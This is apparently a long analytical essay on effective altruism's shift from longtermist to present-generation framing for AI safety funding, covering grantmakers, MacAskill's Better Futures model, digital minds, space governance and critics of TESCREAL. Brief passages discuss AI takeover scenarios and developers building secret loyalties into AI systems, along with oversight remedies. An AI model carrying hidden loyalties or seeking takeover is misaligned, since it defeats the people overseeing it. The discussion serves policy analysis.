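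MacAskill's ten-year period runs until 2032, so AI progress could still slow in time to test what he said, and more now depends on whether it does. A long slowdown would leave 80,000 Hours with a narrower body of advice and Coefficient Giving with large new organisations to support. Coefficient Giving has some protection, since it thinks most of its AI work is worth doing even if transformative AI is far off, and it has kept teams that don't plan around a single date. Recruits who joined because they feared for their own lives might find it harder to wait.

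### Extinction or a smaller catastrophe?

Longtermism can affect which grants a funder makes even if nobody needs to accept it to enter the field. In the comments on *Talking about longtermism isn't very important*, the post's author agreed that people don't have to be longtermists to support work on global catastrophic risks, but that longtermism clearly influences how much a funder such as Open Philanthropy favours preventing extinction over preventing disasters that humanity would survive. She credited this point to Max Nadeau.

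Suppose a biosecurity team can afford one of two projects. The first lowers the chance of a pandemic that kills 1% of humanity by one percentage point. The second lowers the chance of a pandemic that kills everyone by 0.005 percentage points.

| Project | Present lives saved | Future lives saved, if there could be 10<sup>14</sup> |
|---|---|---|
| Prevent the smaller pandemic | 800,000 | Few, if humanity recovers |
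| Prevent the extinction pandemic | 400,000 | 5 billion |

Someone who counts only people alive today would want the team to prevent the smaller pandemic, while a longtermist would strongly prefer to prevent extinction. Two such team members can agree about every probability and still vote for different grants. Another commenter suspected that this conflict is common, because they expected far more deaths from disasters that kill between 10% and 99% of people than from those that kill nearly everyone.

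Coefficient Giving's biosecurity work appears to lean towards the most extreme pandemics. Berger praised the team's leader, Andrew Snyder-Beattie, for his dedication to reducing "worst-case pandemics". The team's work covers the threat from mirror bacteria, hypothetical organisms built from mirror-image molecules, which immune systems might fail to recognise. But its main defences are protective equipment, safer buildings, methods of detecting unknown pathogens and rapid medical countermeasures. Most of these would also help against an ordinary pandemic, so we can't tell from the grants how much weight the team gives to future people.

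Disagreements of this kind may become more frequent as the field gets richer. One commenter on the same post thought longtermists could work on existential risk alongside everyone else while cheap ways to reduce it remained. Once governments and other funders had paid for those, longtermists would have to specialise in aims few others share, such as ensuring that the future is large and that people don't spread wild animal suffering to other planets. The commenter thought this might take a few decades. It could happen sooner, because AI safety funding is now more than doubling each year.

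### Why a new argument can't take the credit

Between 2023 and 2026, AI systems became far more capable and drew more public attention, and the largest donors had more to give. Each of these changes would probably have increased AI safety grants even if every funder had kept making longtermist arguments. A longtermist who learns that AGI may arrive in five years has as much reason to spend quickly as someone who fears for their own children.

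Coefficient Giving attributed its expansion to developments in AI and expected donations rather than to a new moral argument. The head of its AI safety and biosecurity grantmaking cited shorter timelines, AI systems that can write software with little help, and AI companies' revenues. Coefficient Giving also expected a wave of new donations and wanted organisations to start growing before it arrived, because they need time to hire.

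Good Ventures' available assets rose by roughly 50% after the end of 2023, according to Coefficient Giving. If the foundation had kept giving away the same fraction, its grants would have grown by half, but its AI grants were on course to grow sixfold in two years. Wealth therefore explains only part of the increase. Staff time also affects the totals. *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers* describes money that would sit in an account for another year if the foundation hired one fewer person to investigate grants. A jump in spending may reflect new staff or faster approvals as well as greater concern.

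Technical progress also explains the timing of the funding increase better than the change in language does. Open Philanthropy stopped calling its division "Longtermism" in 2023, but its technical AI safety grants were still only $46 million in 2024. They more than tripled the following year, after staff concluded that better models had made safety research easier. A new message could have a delayed effect, since recruits need several years to become useful researchers, but that would not explain why staff found the research more promising.

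Comparing funders doesn't settle the matter either. By the bulletin's rough estimates, Longview, which dropped "Longtermism" from the name of its public fund, will direct nearly six times as much to AI safety in 2026 as in 2025. The Survival and Flourishing Fund, which still aims at the long-term survival and flourishing of sentient life, will give slightly less than in 2025. But Longview advises many wealthy people, while the Survival and Flourishing Fund depends mainly on one donor, the programmer and investor Jaan Tallinn, so their totals could have diverged like this regardless of what either said about the future.

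The expected wave of new donors should provide better evidence, because many of them will have first heard about AI risk after the language changed. Researchers could ask them why they give, before an adviser suggests an answer, and then see whether those who mention only people alive today choose different grants from the others.

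## What is neglected when the aim is the survival of people alive today?

In a November 2023 post, Tom Barnes wrote that he expected that year's renamings to draw more money and people into work on catastrophic risks, which he welcomed. But he feared that other work would lose support because it matters a lot to longtermists and very little to someone who wants to survive the next few decades, and he gave several examples.

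### What a focus on catastrophe leaves out

Suppose a pandemic kills 99% of humanity and the survivors rebuild. Someone who counts only people now alive would consider this 99% as bad as extinction, while a longtermist who expects 10<sup>14</sup> future lives would consider extinction more than 12,000 times as bad as the pandemic. The term "global catastrophic risk" covers both the pandemic and extinction.

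The comparison assumes that the survivors recover, and people who replied to Barnes disagreed about whether they would. One, who posts as titotal, saw no reason why humanity wouldn't recover, and thought global catastrophes might be many orders of magnitude more likely than extinction. Another, Pablo, answered that a few thousand survivors would remain vulnerable to other dangers for a long time. If there is a 10% chance that they never recover, the expected loss from the pandemic is 10<sup>13</sup> future lives, a tenth of the loss from extinction. Such pandemics would then be the greater worry if they were more than ten times as likely as extinction. A longtermist therefore loses less by grouping the two disasters together if the survivors are less likely to recover.

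Barnes also compared a mediocre future with a great one. If the best future humanity could achieve is worth 100 units and extinction is worth 0, a future in which humanity survives but realises only 1% of its potential is worth 1. Replacing certain extinction with this mediocre future gains 1 unit, while turning the mediocre future into the best one gains 99.

The contrast is sharper when extinction is only a possibility. If the risk is 10%, eliminating it gains 0.1 units (10% of 1). Raising the value of the future from 1 unit to 1.12 in the 90% of cases where humanity survives gains slightly more (90% of 0.12, or 0.108). But these figures measure how much there is to gain, not how much a grant could achieve. A funder who knows how to reduce the risk of extinction, but doesn't know how to improve the future by 12%, should still work on reducing the risk.

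People alive today might hardly notice if the future reached only 1% of its potential. Such a future could still make them rich, healthy and free, and most of the lost value would have gone to people not yet born. But Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, pointed out that existing people could also have a large stake in how good the future is, because advanced technology might make their lives more than 1,000 times better, for example by letting them live indefinitely. He added that speeding up AI might do more for them than making it safe if the only experiences that count are those fairly similar to today's.

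Barnes's list also includes work that isn't aimed at preventing a particular disaster, such as reforming institutions, research on priorities, and "patient philanthropy", which means investing money now to give away later. He noted that preventing extinction could do harm if the future contains more suffering than happiness, perhaps because factory farming continues indefinitely. A commenter under *Talking about longtermism isn't very important* wrote that some effective altruists think farmed and wild animals suffer so much that the near future is bad on balance, while the distant future could be incredibly good. According to the commenter, they need longtermism to explain why they want humanity to survive this century.

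### Survival multiplied by value

In August 2025, MacAskill (2025), in *Introducing Better Futures*, turned a similar comparison into a simple model:

expected value of the future = chance of survival × value of the future if humanity survives

"Survival" here means avoiding both extinction and permanent disempowerment, for example by AI. MacAskill puts the chance of survival this century above 80% and the value of the future, given survival, below 10% of the best that humanity could feasibly achieve. The table shows how many percentage points humanity would gain on that scale by completely solving each problem.

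| Chance of survival | Value if humanity survives | Gain from guaranteeing survival | Gain from achieving the best future | Second gain ÷ first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 10% | 2 | 72 | 36 |
| 95% | 5% | 0.25 | 90.25 | 361 |
| 99% | 1% | 0.01 | 98.01 | 9,801 |
| 5% | 10% | 9.5 | 4.5 | 0.5 |

The first three rows are MacAskill's examples. With the figures in the top row, raising the value of the future from 10% to 12.5% would be as good as eliminating the 20% risk. The bottom row applies his model to someone almost as pessimistic about survival as Yudkowsky and Soares. Survival should matter about twice as much to that person as improving the future's value, even though they expect a poor future if humanity survives.

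MacAskill thinks improving the future is a larger and more neglected problem than survival but probably harder to work on. He puts the two "in the same ballpark" and does not conclude that improving the future deserves 36 times the effort. He considers it more neglected partly because most people already want to protect themselves and their families from a catastrophe. If he is right, the popularity of the present-generation argument gives longtermists a reason to work on something other than survival.

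The result depends heavily on the low value MacAskill gives to an ordinary good future. He thinks a society like ours without its worst flaws, which is how many people picture utopia, could achieve only a tiny fraction of the value possible. Someone who thinks it would achieve 90% would reach the opposite conclusion. With an 80% chance of survival, guaranteeing survival would then gain 18 points and perfecting the future only 8.

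Future people might also reach a great future without help from anyone today. Forethought's *Better Futures*, the series that MacAskill's essay introduces, considers whether groups with different values could trade. People with modest ideas of utopia might take the Milky Way and leave the other galaxies to those who want as many happy lives as possible, which would give both groups nearly everything they wanted. But trade would be impossible if a dictator controlled everything, and even where it was possible, one group could extort concessions by threatening to create something the other hates. If bad things count 100 times as heavily as good ones, using just 1% of all resources to carry out the worst threats would make the whole future worse than nothing.

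MacAskill names several promising areas for work, including preventing a small group from seizing power, giving AI systems good values, and improving decisions about space and the rights of digital beings. Few of these would be listed as ways to stop AI from killing everyone.

MacAskill elsewhere calls good values "AI character". Forethought distinguishes three kinds of AI: one that wants to do good, one that lets people correct it, and one that cannot do harm even if it tries. An AI of the second or third kind could be safe and still help a selfish user do terrible things. According to *Will MacAskill on why AI character matters even more than you think*, a handful of people inside AI companies decide how models respond to millions of users on politics and ethics. They also influence what a model would do if someone asked it to help with a power grab, which people alive today have plenty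 of reason to care about.

An AI's character might matter even if safety work fails. An AI that cared about people to some degree might take over without violence and leave them a flourishing society on Earth. MacAskill concedes that developers who failed badly enough to lose control of an AI would probably also have failed to give it good values.

### Would the effects last?

The usual objection is that these effects will "wash out" over time, with extinction as the clearest exception. Greaves and MacAskill had accepted this objection for some decisions.

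MacAskill replies partly by questioning the exception. If humans died out but most other mammals survived, he thinks it more likely than not that another species would eventually build a civilisation. If none did, he gives about even odds that aliens would one day settle this part of the universe. If both chances are 50%, there is a 75% chance that another civilisation would replace ours. Preventing human extinction would then most likely affect which civilisation exists here, with only a 25% chance of affecting whether there is one at all.

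The point is stronger for AI takeover, since AI systems that disempowered humanity would probably build their own civilisation. Anyone who considers this a disaster for the distant future already believes that some civilisations are better than others and that people can predict which. This is a fair reply to longtermists who fund AI safety but dismiss other attempts to improve the future, though it doesn't show that their predictions are accurate.

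He also argues that advanced AI could end the constant change that made past decisions fade. Rulers have always died, and their successors have had other ideas. A country that dominated the world after AGI could preserve its constitution much longer:

1. Its leaders train an AGI to understand the constitution and to make enforcing it the system's goal.
2. They give the AGI the power to do so, for instance by building police and military robots that obey the constitution.
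3. They store copies of the AGI in several places, so that no accident or attack can destroy them all.
4. As the working copies learn and change, the leaders reload the original to check that the goal has stayed the same.

Leaders might also live indefinitely, or choose the values of the people and AI systems that come after them. MacAskill imagines Stalin filling the Politburo, the police and the army with digital copies of himself. He expects about a third of the uncertainty over the value of the future to disappear this century, mostly for reasons other than extinction or AI takeover. This estimate is his own judgement, but even a modest chance of a permanent constitution would make its contents important to a longtermist.

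Predicting which changes would be good is harder. *Talking about longtermism isn't very important* suggests that effects might persist if people now live at a turning point in history, but leans towards the objection that nobody can foresee those effects. A permanent law could turn out to be a mistake. MacAskill's main answer is to keep options open so that wiser people can decide later. He also admits that many of his practical suggestions may prove misguided or even harmful.

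### Digital minds

MacAskill, a moral philosopher, told 80,000 Hours that AI companies were trying to build human-level AI with no vision of a society shared by people and "trillions of AI beings". He said he had "no clue" what a good society of that kind would look like. Someone would first have to find out whether AI systems can have experiences and whether anything can be good or bad for them.

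In June 2024, Good Ventures, the largest funder of AI safety and the source of most of Open Philanthropy's money, declined to fund this research. It announced that it would leave several areas, together less than 5% of its yearly grantmaking, and would not enter new ones by default. It said that working on so many subjects had "stretched us too thin". It stressed that Good Ventures, not Open Philanthropy's staff, had made the decision, and that the decision didn't reflect the value of the work.

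Good Ventures didn't name the areas in its post. Alexander Berger of Open Philanthropy gave the example of research on the moral status of digital minds, a possible new field that his staff had wanted to explore but Good Ventures did not plan to fund. The decision therefore mostly prevented new work, but it may also have affected existing work. *Has your organisation lost funding due to the Good Ventures* gives a "speculative estimation" that Rethink Priorities lost significant funding for research on digital sentience.

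Dustin Moskovitz discussed his reasons with critics on the EA Forum. He worried that work on digital minds would make people think AI is dangerous only if it becomes conscious, as in the *Terminator* films. He later took back part of what he had written because he thought readers had misunderstood it, and he objected that they treated everything as a matter of public relations. He also mentioned limited energy and a lack of conviction about some causes, but he did not argue in this discussion that only people alive today matter.

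Good Ventures changed its mind in less than sixteen months. On 1 October 2025, Open Philanthropy said that Good Ventures would again consider recommendations on digital minds and some proposals about the long-range future, case by case. *Digital Minds in 2025* lists the change among several new opportunities in the field. Anthropic planned to have some of its research fellows work on the welfare of AI models, and the company Conscium had paid to start the organisation PRISM. The Astera Institute planned to spend more than $600 million over ten years on how the brain produces consciousness, thought and behaviour. That research could help people judge whether an AI is conscious, but most of it is neuroscience, so the spending shouldn't count as funding for digital minds.

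Other donors had begun funding this area before the reversal. In May 2025, Longview Philanthropy, the Navigation Fund and Macroscopic Ventures set up a Digital Sentience Consortium, which offered fellowships for researchers and for people changing careers. zdgroff (2025) announced it in *Digital sentience funding opportunities*, calling the area "seriously overlooked" but noting that 22 of the 123 pages in Anthropic's report on its Claude 4 models dealt with their possible moral status. The three funders also offered to help found organisations, sometimes with free operational support, according to Longview Philanthropy's *Request for Proposals*.

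Longview invited another round of applications by July 2026. *New round of digital minds funding opportunities at Longview* asks for more work on whether an AI could experience something as good or bad, which researchers had discussed far less than consciousness. It also reports growing interest in how society should respond if AI systems have moral status, or if people merely believe they do. These calls for proposals show what donors want to support, but not how much they have given.

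Concern for living people justifies only some of the work on AI welfare and rights. People will have to live with whatever legal rights governments give to AI systems, and many may become attached to a chatbot they believe is conscious. Forethought also argues that an AI with decent treatment and some economic rights would have less reason to try to take over, so treating AI well might make people safer. But if an AI can suffer, the strongest reason to prevent its suffering is the harm to the AI.

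An advocate who mentions only people will find that reason hard to use. Allies who endorsed the Pro-Human Declaration may also resist it, since the declaration opposes designing AI systems that would deserve legal personhood. The two sides could still agree not to build such systems, but they would disagree sharply about what to do if a company had already built one.

### Human power over other humans

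A would-be dictator has always needed soldiers and officials, who may refuse to obey. AI could remove that obstacle. Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, whose analysis MacAskill summarises in Forethought's series, describe three ways this might happen. Developers could make AI systems loyal to one leader instead of to an institution, they could build secret loyalties into systems that appear normal, or a small group could get sole access to AI that is exceptionally good at strategy, cyberattacks or weapons design.

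They suggest fairly ordinary remedies. Governments could require AI to obey the law and refuse to help with a coup, buy military AI from more than one supplier, and let several branches of government inspect it. AI companies could test for hidden loyalties and prevent even their senior executives from changing a model without oversight.

Many people already defend democracy, as Forethought acknowledges, but the danger that advanced AI could add is neglected. MacAskill has guessed that effective altruists and people in AI safety still devote 10 to 100 times as much money and labour, adjusted for quality, to AI safety as to extreme concentrations of human power. Interest seems to be growing, however. The 16 people who answered his survey at a meeting on existential security ranked AI-enabled concentration of power as a higher priority than misaligned AI, though such a small group may not represent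 the field.

Of the causes on MacAskill's list, preventing a coup is the one that the present-generation argument most clearly supports. People don't have to be longtermists to fear a coup, and campaigners such as FLI's Anthony Aguirre already warn about power in the hands of a few billionaires. But for someone who is 40 now, a dictatorship that lasts 60 years is almost as bad as one that lasts a million years. Longtermists consider the million-year dictatorship far worse, so they will put more effort into making sure that any regime can end.

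Longtermists and people focused on the present generation may also disagree about how to reduce the risk of extinction. If a single country or project used a large lead in AI to slow down at the most dangerous stage, as Aschenbrenner hoped the United States would, everyone alive might be safer from misaligned AI, but one group would have enormous power afterward. Forethought would accept a single leader only with strong protections, such as splitting power between several companies or between allied democracies. Someone who cared mainly about surviving the next ten years might accept weaker protections.

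### Space and institutions that last

Part of the subject of space could become urgent soon after AGI, even though it sounds the most remote of these subjects. The Sun gives off roughly a billion times as much energy as reaches the Earth. A country or company that used robots to claim a large share of it could outgrow all its rivals without attacking them. Nearly all other resources lie outside the solar system. MacAskill thinks it more likely than not that a settled star system would be easier to defend than to conquer, because an attacker would have to cross enormous distances and the defender could see it coming. If so, the first groups to arrive might keep what they took for as long as civilisation lasts.

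Existing law gives little guidance. It is unclear which private uses of space resources would violate the Outer Space Treaty, and since 2015 the United States has let its citizens and companies own what they extract from asteroids and the Moon. Forethought suggests rules that would take effect only when needed, for example once the space economy reached 1% of the size of Earth's. Toby Ord proposed that new laws or treaties include a clause requiring international agreement before anyone travels beyond the solar system. Such a clause might meet little opposition now, because hardly anyone expects it to apply to them.

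MacAskill would also put an expiry date on any major law or institution created during the transition to AGI. Thomas Jefferson wanted every law to lapse after 19 years because "the earth belongs always to the living". Countries tried something similar when they created Intelsat, the first global network of communications satellites. They began under temporary agreements, started negotiating permanent ones after five years, and brought those into force four years later. The temporary stage helped persuade countries other than the United States to join. One drawback is that rivals may spend heavily on gaining influence before each renewal.

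Forethought's researchers are among the few who study how these questions would change after AGI. Specialists in space law mostly don't plan for very rapid expansion into space within 10 to 30 years, presumably because they think it extremely unlikely. The subject also lacks a funding programme like the one for digital minds. Good Ventures is willing to consider work on the long-range future, which might help, but it has only invited individual proposals.

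The fear that a rival will control the solar system's energy is a national-security argument that concerns people alive now. Expiry dates would protect them too. Jefferson defended the living against laws made by the dead, and future people would need the same protection from us. Of all the work discussed here, a rule about other galaxies depends most on longtermism, because it does almost nothing for people alive today unless they expect to live for thousands of years.

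### How much does the framing explain?

Longtermists gave these questions little attention even before the present-generation argument became common, which suggests that the argument did not cause the neglect. A commenter named Arepo told Barnes in 2023 that longtermists had concentrated on extinction and were "seriously dropping the ball on trajectory changes", with little justification except that trajectory changes are hard to think about. MacAskill wrote in 2025 that people with longtermist motives still neglected the subject, twelve years after Beckstead had drawn attention to it.

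The difficulty of the work is a better explanation for this neglect. Researchers can test whether a model conceals its aims, but not whether a constitution will still be good in a million years. When Open Philanthropy renamed its AI programme, it described research on achieving AI's greatest benefits as "nascent" and said it was still developing its thinking. Funders usually find it easier to support a field that already has researchers, methods and some way of measuring progress.

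A longtermist who expects AGI within five years and thinks it may kill everyone has good reason to work on that risk first, since extinction would end any chance of improving institutions. This argument is weaker for decisions that may become permanent in the same period. For example, if a government writes the rules for superintelligence in year five, someone has to think about those rules before then.

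The history of digital minds funding also counts against the idea that framing is the main cause of the neglect. Good Ventures cited limited attention, and Moskovitz worried about how the subject would affect public understanding of AI safety. Longview helped pay for the neglected research eighteen months after removing "longtermism" from its public fund's name. Open Philanthropy became more open to work on better futures at about the time it gave its AI programme a name that mentions neither catastrophe nor future generations.

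The framing could still influence who enters the field and what the public will support. Someone who joins because AI might kill their family has little reason to spend a career on the ownership of distant stars. *Talking about longtermism isn't very important* says that some work on better futures, unlike work on survival, probably needs longtermism. It adds that the practical advice, such as strengthening institutions and preventing concentrations of power, might be much the same for everyone.

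The issues that get neglected are only partly those that matter least to people alive today. Work on space governance benefits them least and gets little attention, while work on concentration of power benefits them much more and attracts many campaigners. But space governance is also harder to influence and seems less urgent, and those differences would produce the same ranking. Work on digital minds benefits living people fairly little, yet it has fellowships, dedicated calls for proposals and staff at a leading AI company. A few committed donors were enough to start that field, regardless of what most of the public cared about.

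## Is the new framing honest?

Some people who warn that AI could kill everyone alive today also believe that most of what would be lost lies in the far future. Critics within effective altruism have asked whether those people can honestly leave that belief out. Critics outside the movement suspect that longtermism still guides AI safety, and that talk of the present generation only makes it more respectable.

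### A public reason and a private one

Barnes wrote in his 2023 post that it "feels somewhat deceptive" to drop the language of longtermism purely for marketing, with no change in motives. He thought it was probably bad, as a general rule, to give people one reason to do something while wanting them to do it for another, without telling them.

Vanessa Kosoy replied that she works on technical AI safety and is not a longtermist. The danger to living people is a real reason for her work, so an organisation that cites it is accurately describing the motives of some of its colleagues. Barnes then asked whether someone who gave longtermism almost no credence, and cared about everyone equally, would do more good by donating to AI safety than to global health or animal charities. Kosoy said yes. If she is right, the danger to living people is enough to justify the donation, and a longtermist who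 cites it isn't asking for anything that a fully informed audience would refuse. Barnes guessed that helping farmed animals would do more good, but admitted that he hadn't done the calculations.

He also wondered why so many effective altruists still donate to health charities if preventing catastrophes is the best way to help people alive today. One possible answer is that they don't believe the public argument. Ian David Moss's explanation was that a respected charity evaluator chose global health because it was looking for causes with highly developed evidence, and people then came to think of global health as the best cause of any kind. On his account, a donor who wants to be confident of the result can buy malaria nets, a donor who accepts wide uncertainty can fund AI safety, and both can be sincere.

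### A standard for honest persuasion

A councillor who wants a cycle lane mainly to cut carbon emissions can honestly tell shopkeepers that it will bring them customers, as long as she believes it will. But she would mislead them if, to cut emissions, she had chosen a route that avoids their street and didn't tell them.

The same standard applies to AI safety. Advocates can honestly give an audience a reason they accept themselves, as long as they think it is strong enough to support the request and they don't deny or hide another reason that changes the recommendation. Someone who shares Greaves and MacAskill's cautious assumptions can honestly tell a government that AI endangers its citizens and that AI safety deserves far more spending. But they can't honestly tell a donor that AI safety is the cheapest way to save people alive today, because those assumptions imply a cost of $12,500 per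 life, compared with about $5,000 for a good health charity.

Shulman and Thornley meet this standard, although they advise longtermists to argue in politics from costs and benefits to living citizens. They published the advice under their own names and said that this argument and the longtermist one lead to different conclusions about refuges to help civilisation recover. A lobbyist who told officials that an expensive refuge was good value for living citizens, while privately supporting it for the sake of future generations, would not meet the standard.

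Giving What We Can's renamed cause area is a closer case. Townsend said openly that the category could include recommendations that make sense only to a longtermist. There, the longtermist reason does change where the money goes, so a donor needs to know it before giving. Someone who sees only the words "reducing global catastrophic risks" would not learn this, though the name of the Long-Term Future Fund, one of the two funds that were to share the money, is a fairly clear hint.

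Claire Zabel's proposed pitch, that people and their loved ones "might literally die", is also honest for now, because she believed the danger was real and possibly close. Her memo was public too, though few recruits were likely to read it. But she thought the wellbeing of digital minds could come to conflict with preventing misalignment. If it did, a recruiter who favoured digital minds would have to tell recruits so, because they had joined to keep people alive.

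In a footnote to *The toxic ideology of longtermism* (2023), the philosopher Alice Crary describes a different gap between public and private reasons. She observes that MacAskill defends weak longtermism in books for the public and strong longtermism in scholarly work. MacAskill hasn't hidden this, since he has publicly explained his reasons and put his name to the paper defending the stronger claim. The difference would matter to people deciding how much to give up for future people, since the strong version could demand much more.

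### Is "it might kill you" misleading?

Arepo, a forum user who replied to Barnes, thought the renamings were less dishonest than the earlier pitches. Nanda and Alexander had wanted advocates to say that AI might kill "you and everyone you know". Arepo called this "very misleading" if the speaker cares only about disasters from which humanity would never recover. Arepo estimated that effective altruists typically set the threshold for such a disaster at about 0.01% of people surviving, or some 800,000 today.

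Suppose a listener faces a 2% chance of a pandemic that kills half of humanity and a 0.2% chance of one that kills everyone. The first gives the listener a 1% chance of dying and the second a 0.2% chance, so five-sixths of the listener's risk comes from the pandemic that humanity would survive. If the speaker works only on preventing the one that kills everyone, a listener who donates out of fear for their own life is mostly funding the speaker's goal of preventing extinction.

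The objection is much weaker for AI than for pandemics. An AI that wiped out humanity would kill the listener too, so longtermists and people worried about their own lives fear the same event. The objection also doesn't fit Nanda, who cared more about living people than about distant generations. Alexander thought extinction was "extra bad", which doesn't imply indifference to a disaster that kills half of humanity. Arepo suggested that some longtermists might "conceivably even promote" smaller catastrophes, but gave no example of anyone doing so.

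Funders' spending is also evidence against the charge of dishonesty. Even Coefficient Giving's biosecurity team, which appears to prioritise the worst pandemics, mostly funds defences that would also help in ordinary ones.

Longtermist writing on climate change gives Arepo more support. As Crary reports, Toby Ord thought humanity's long-term potential could survive even thirteen degrees of warming, terrible as that would be, and MacAskill's best guess was that some people would survive fifteen degrees. Both rank climate change below AI and engineered pathogens because they think it less likely to end humanity, but a reader who wants to know what is most likely to kill them needs a different ranking.

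Arepo also thought effective altruists were "far too sanguine" about whether survivors of a collapse would ever settle space. If Arepo is right, longtermists have good reason to prevent smaller catastrophes too, and the warning to living people fairly describes what longtermists want. Arepo therefore welcomed a real shift in focus towards global catastrophic risks. Zabel's memo left "a very bad taste" because Arepo read it as advice to change only the presentation.

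### Does longtermism still run the field?

Timnit Gebru, who founded the Distributed AI Research Institute, and the philosopher Émile P. Torres, a former longtermist, make a much broader accusation. In a 2024 paper, they group seven movements under the acronym TESCREAL: transhumanism, Extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. Transhumanists want technology to give people new abilities and much longer lives. Extropians and cosmists look forward to settling space and creating new kinds of minds, and singularitarians expect a superhuman intelligence fairly soon.

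In DAIR's *The TESCREAL Bundle*, Gebru and Torres trace much of the drive to build AGI to the twentieth-century Anglo-American eugenics tradition. They argue that racism, ableism and other eugenic attitudes remain widespread in the movement to build AGI, which harms marginalised groups and centralises power. They also accuse the movement of using the language of "safety" and "benefiting humanity" to "evade accountability".

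In *TESCREAL*, a later reference entry, Torres dates the movement to the early 1990s and its great influence in Silicon Valley to about 2015. Gebru and Torres are therefore mainly criticising the ideas behind AGI, including longtermism, rather than the new names of 2023. Their only complaint about presentation is about the language of safety.

They also argue, independently of this history, that AGI is too poorly defined for anyone to test it properly for safety. According to the abstract reproduced by the Center for Genetics and Society, engineers can do such testing only when a system is built for a definite purpose. If they are right, a company that promises "safe AGI" misleads the public whether or not it mentions future generations. Evaluators can still test a model for particular dangers, such as helping with cyberattacks, but a model that passes isn't necessarily safe in every use.

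Crary's April 2026 talk, *How philosophers are giving ideological cover to big AI*, called longtermism the "main ideological instrument" through which AI companies present their work as philanthropy. Her evidence was historical and financial. Nick Bostrom joined an Extropian email list as a graduate student, co-founded the World Transhumanist Association in 1998 and coined the term "existential risk" in 2002. Twenty years later, Elon Musk linked to Bostrom's "Astronomical Waste" and called it "likely the most important paper ever written". FLI has received $14 million from Musk and $650 million from Vitalik Buterin, a co-creator of the cryptocurrency Ethereum.

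These links show that longtermism appealed to rich technologists and that their money helped it spread, but not that it serves AI companies. FLI has campaigned for a ban on superintelligence, which is what these companies most want to build. Crary mentions that Eliezer Yudkowsky wants to halt AI research, yet she describes the people worried about extinction as thinking that building AGI matters more than justice and the environment. Her description fits safety-minded founders of AI companies better than it fits people trying to stop them.

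She says these worried people often try to block other regulation, and as evidence she quotes a remark that issues such as racial justice are not "as existentially serious as" machines taking over. The remark ranks the problems but doesn't oppose any law.

### Did longtermists hide their origins?

Crary also objects that Ord's and MacAskill's books on longtermism "omit all mention of transhumanism", although Bostrom had developed the view from transhumanist ideas. She argues that longtermism came before effective altruism, and that Yudkowsky used the phrase "effective altruism" in 2007, four years before Ord and MacAskill chose it as a name. Her own 2023 article had called longtermism "an outgrowth of Effective Altruism".

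The dates support part of the newer account, since Bostrom published "Astronomical Waste" six years before Ord and MacAskill founded Giving What We Can. But Giving What We Can worked only on global poverty at first. Although Ord knew Bostrom and wrote on one of Yudkowsky's blogs, these connections don't show that concern about poverty was a cover for an interest in AI.

Ord didn't conceal the idea behind the missing word either. He wrote in *The Precipice* that preserving humanity forever "as it is now" may squander its legacy, and Crary quoted this in 2023 to show Ord's sympathy for changing human nature. Readers of the book could see his opinion, though they might not learn where it came from.

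Whether the omission matters depends on what the audience is deciding. Someone can support tests for dangerous AI without knowing what the author thinks about human enhancement. That view matters much more when the question is whether digital beings should one day replace people. An advocate who hoped for that outcome but asked religious groups to help defend a "human future" would be hiding a reason that changes the recommendation.

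### Torres's quotations

Longtermists accuse Torres of quoting them selectively in his essays for *Aeon* and *Current Affairs*. Torres quoted Bostrom as saying that the top four priorities should all be to reduce existential risk, but left out the start of the sentence, "For standard utilitarians". Bostrom isn't a utilitarian, and was working out what the theory implies. Torres also quoted his description of a recoverable disaster as "a small misstep for mankind". In the next sentence, Bostrom suggests that people should perhaps regard both a collapse of civilisation and an existential catastrophe as "unimaginably bad outcomes".

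The dispute over Nick Beckstead's dissertation is harder to settle. He argued that saving a life in a rich country may be substantially more important than saving one in a poor country, because people in rich countries are more innovative and economically productive. Torres claimed that the passage could be used to show that longtermism supports white supremacy.

Defenders answer that Beckstead added the condition "all else being equal", and that in practice a donation saves more lives in poor countries. As a graduate student earning about $20,000 a year, he gave thousands of dollars to fight global poverty. He later added a note to the dissertation denying that lives in rich countries have more intrinsic value. Crary mentions this note but objects that Beckstead hasn't rejected the reasoning behind the passage.

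The full context shows that Bostrom and Beckstead weren't giving practical advice. But the underlying problem remains, because if a life's effect on the distant future determines how much it matters to save it, some people's lives will count for more than others'. Someone who argues only from the danger to people alive today doesn't need that premise.

### Shared ideas or a single ideology?

In *The "TESCREAL" Bungle*, Brennan accepts that the acronym draws attention to assumptions many people in Silicon Valley share without noticing. Yudkowsky would halt AI research, while the investor Marc Andreessen thinks delay causes deaths, but both expect the future to become very strange very soon. Brennan objects that Torres treats anyone who holds one of the ideas in the acronym as holding all of them, when an effective altruist can worry about AI without being a transhumanist. *Unsocial Intelligence*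 (2024) similarly warns that sceptics of AGI, including Gebru and Torres, may treat their target as more unified than it is.

Gebru's reaction to Yoshua Bengio illustrates the risk that *Unsocial Intelligence* describes. When Bengio wrote about "rogue AI" in 2023 and cited Bostrom, she said he had decided to "FULLY align himself" with the TESCREAL bundle, according to People of Color in Tech's *Tech Elite’s AI Ideologies Have Racist Foundations, Say AI Ethicists* (2023). Citing Bostrom is weak evidence that Bengio accepts all seven ideologies in the bundle. He has since asked developers to isolate their models during tests and report security incidents, and he could want both without having any opinion about space settlement.

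Brennan thinks the real disagreement is about facts. Whether someone worries more about AI than about climate change depends on whether they expect AI to cause human extinction within 30 years. Brennan also points out that Torres objects to longtermists for raising money, advising people on how to talk to journalists and trying not to put people off, which all social movements do. That is a fair defence of choosing better words, but it doesn't excuse hiding a reason that affects the recommendation.

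### Critics for whom the label matters little

Loi, Müller and Spielkamp (2025), in *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI*, set out the position of AlgorithmWatch, which investigates how AI affects people's rights. They accept that future people matter but object to longtermism's methods and influence. As evidence of that influence, they cite the $336 million Open Philanthropy had given to AI safety and a fellow it placed with a senator who later helped lead the Senate's work on AI. They don't accuse anyone of relabelling longtermism.

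Loi and colleagues argue that longtermists multiply a speculative probability by an almost unlimited number of future lives, so the result outweighs any present harm. Counting only living people removes much of this problem. A 1% chance of extinction then means 80 million expected deaths, which a government can weigh against poverty or disease. Including 10<sup>14</sup> future lives would raise the figure to a trillion. But the probability is just as speculative either way, and Loi and colleagues also deny that benefits elsewhere can simply outweigh a violation of someone's rights.

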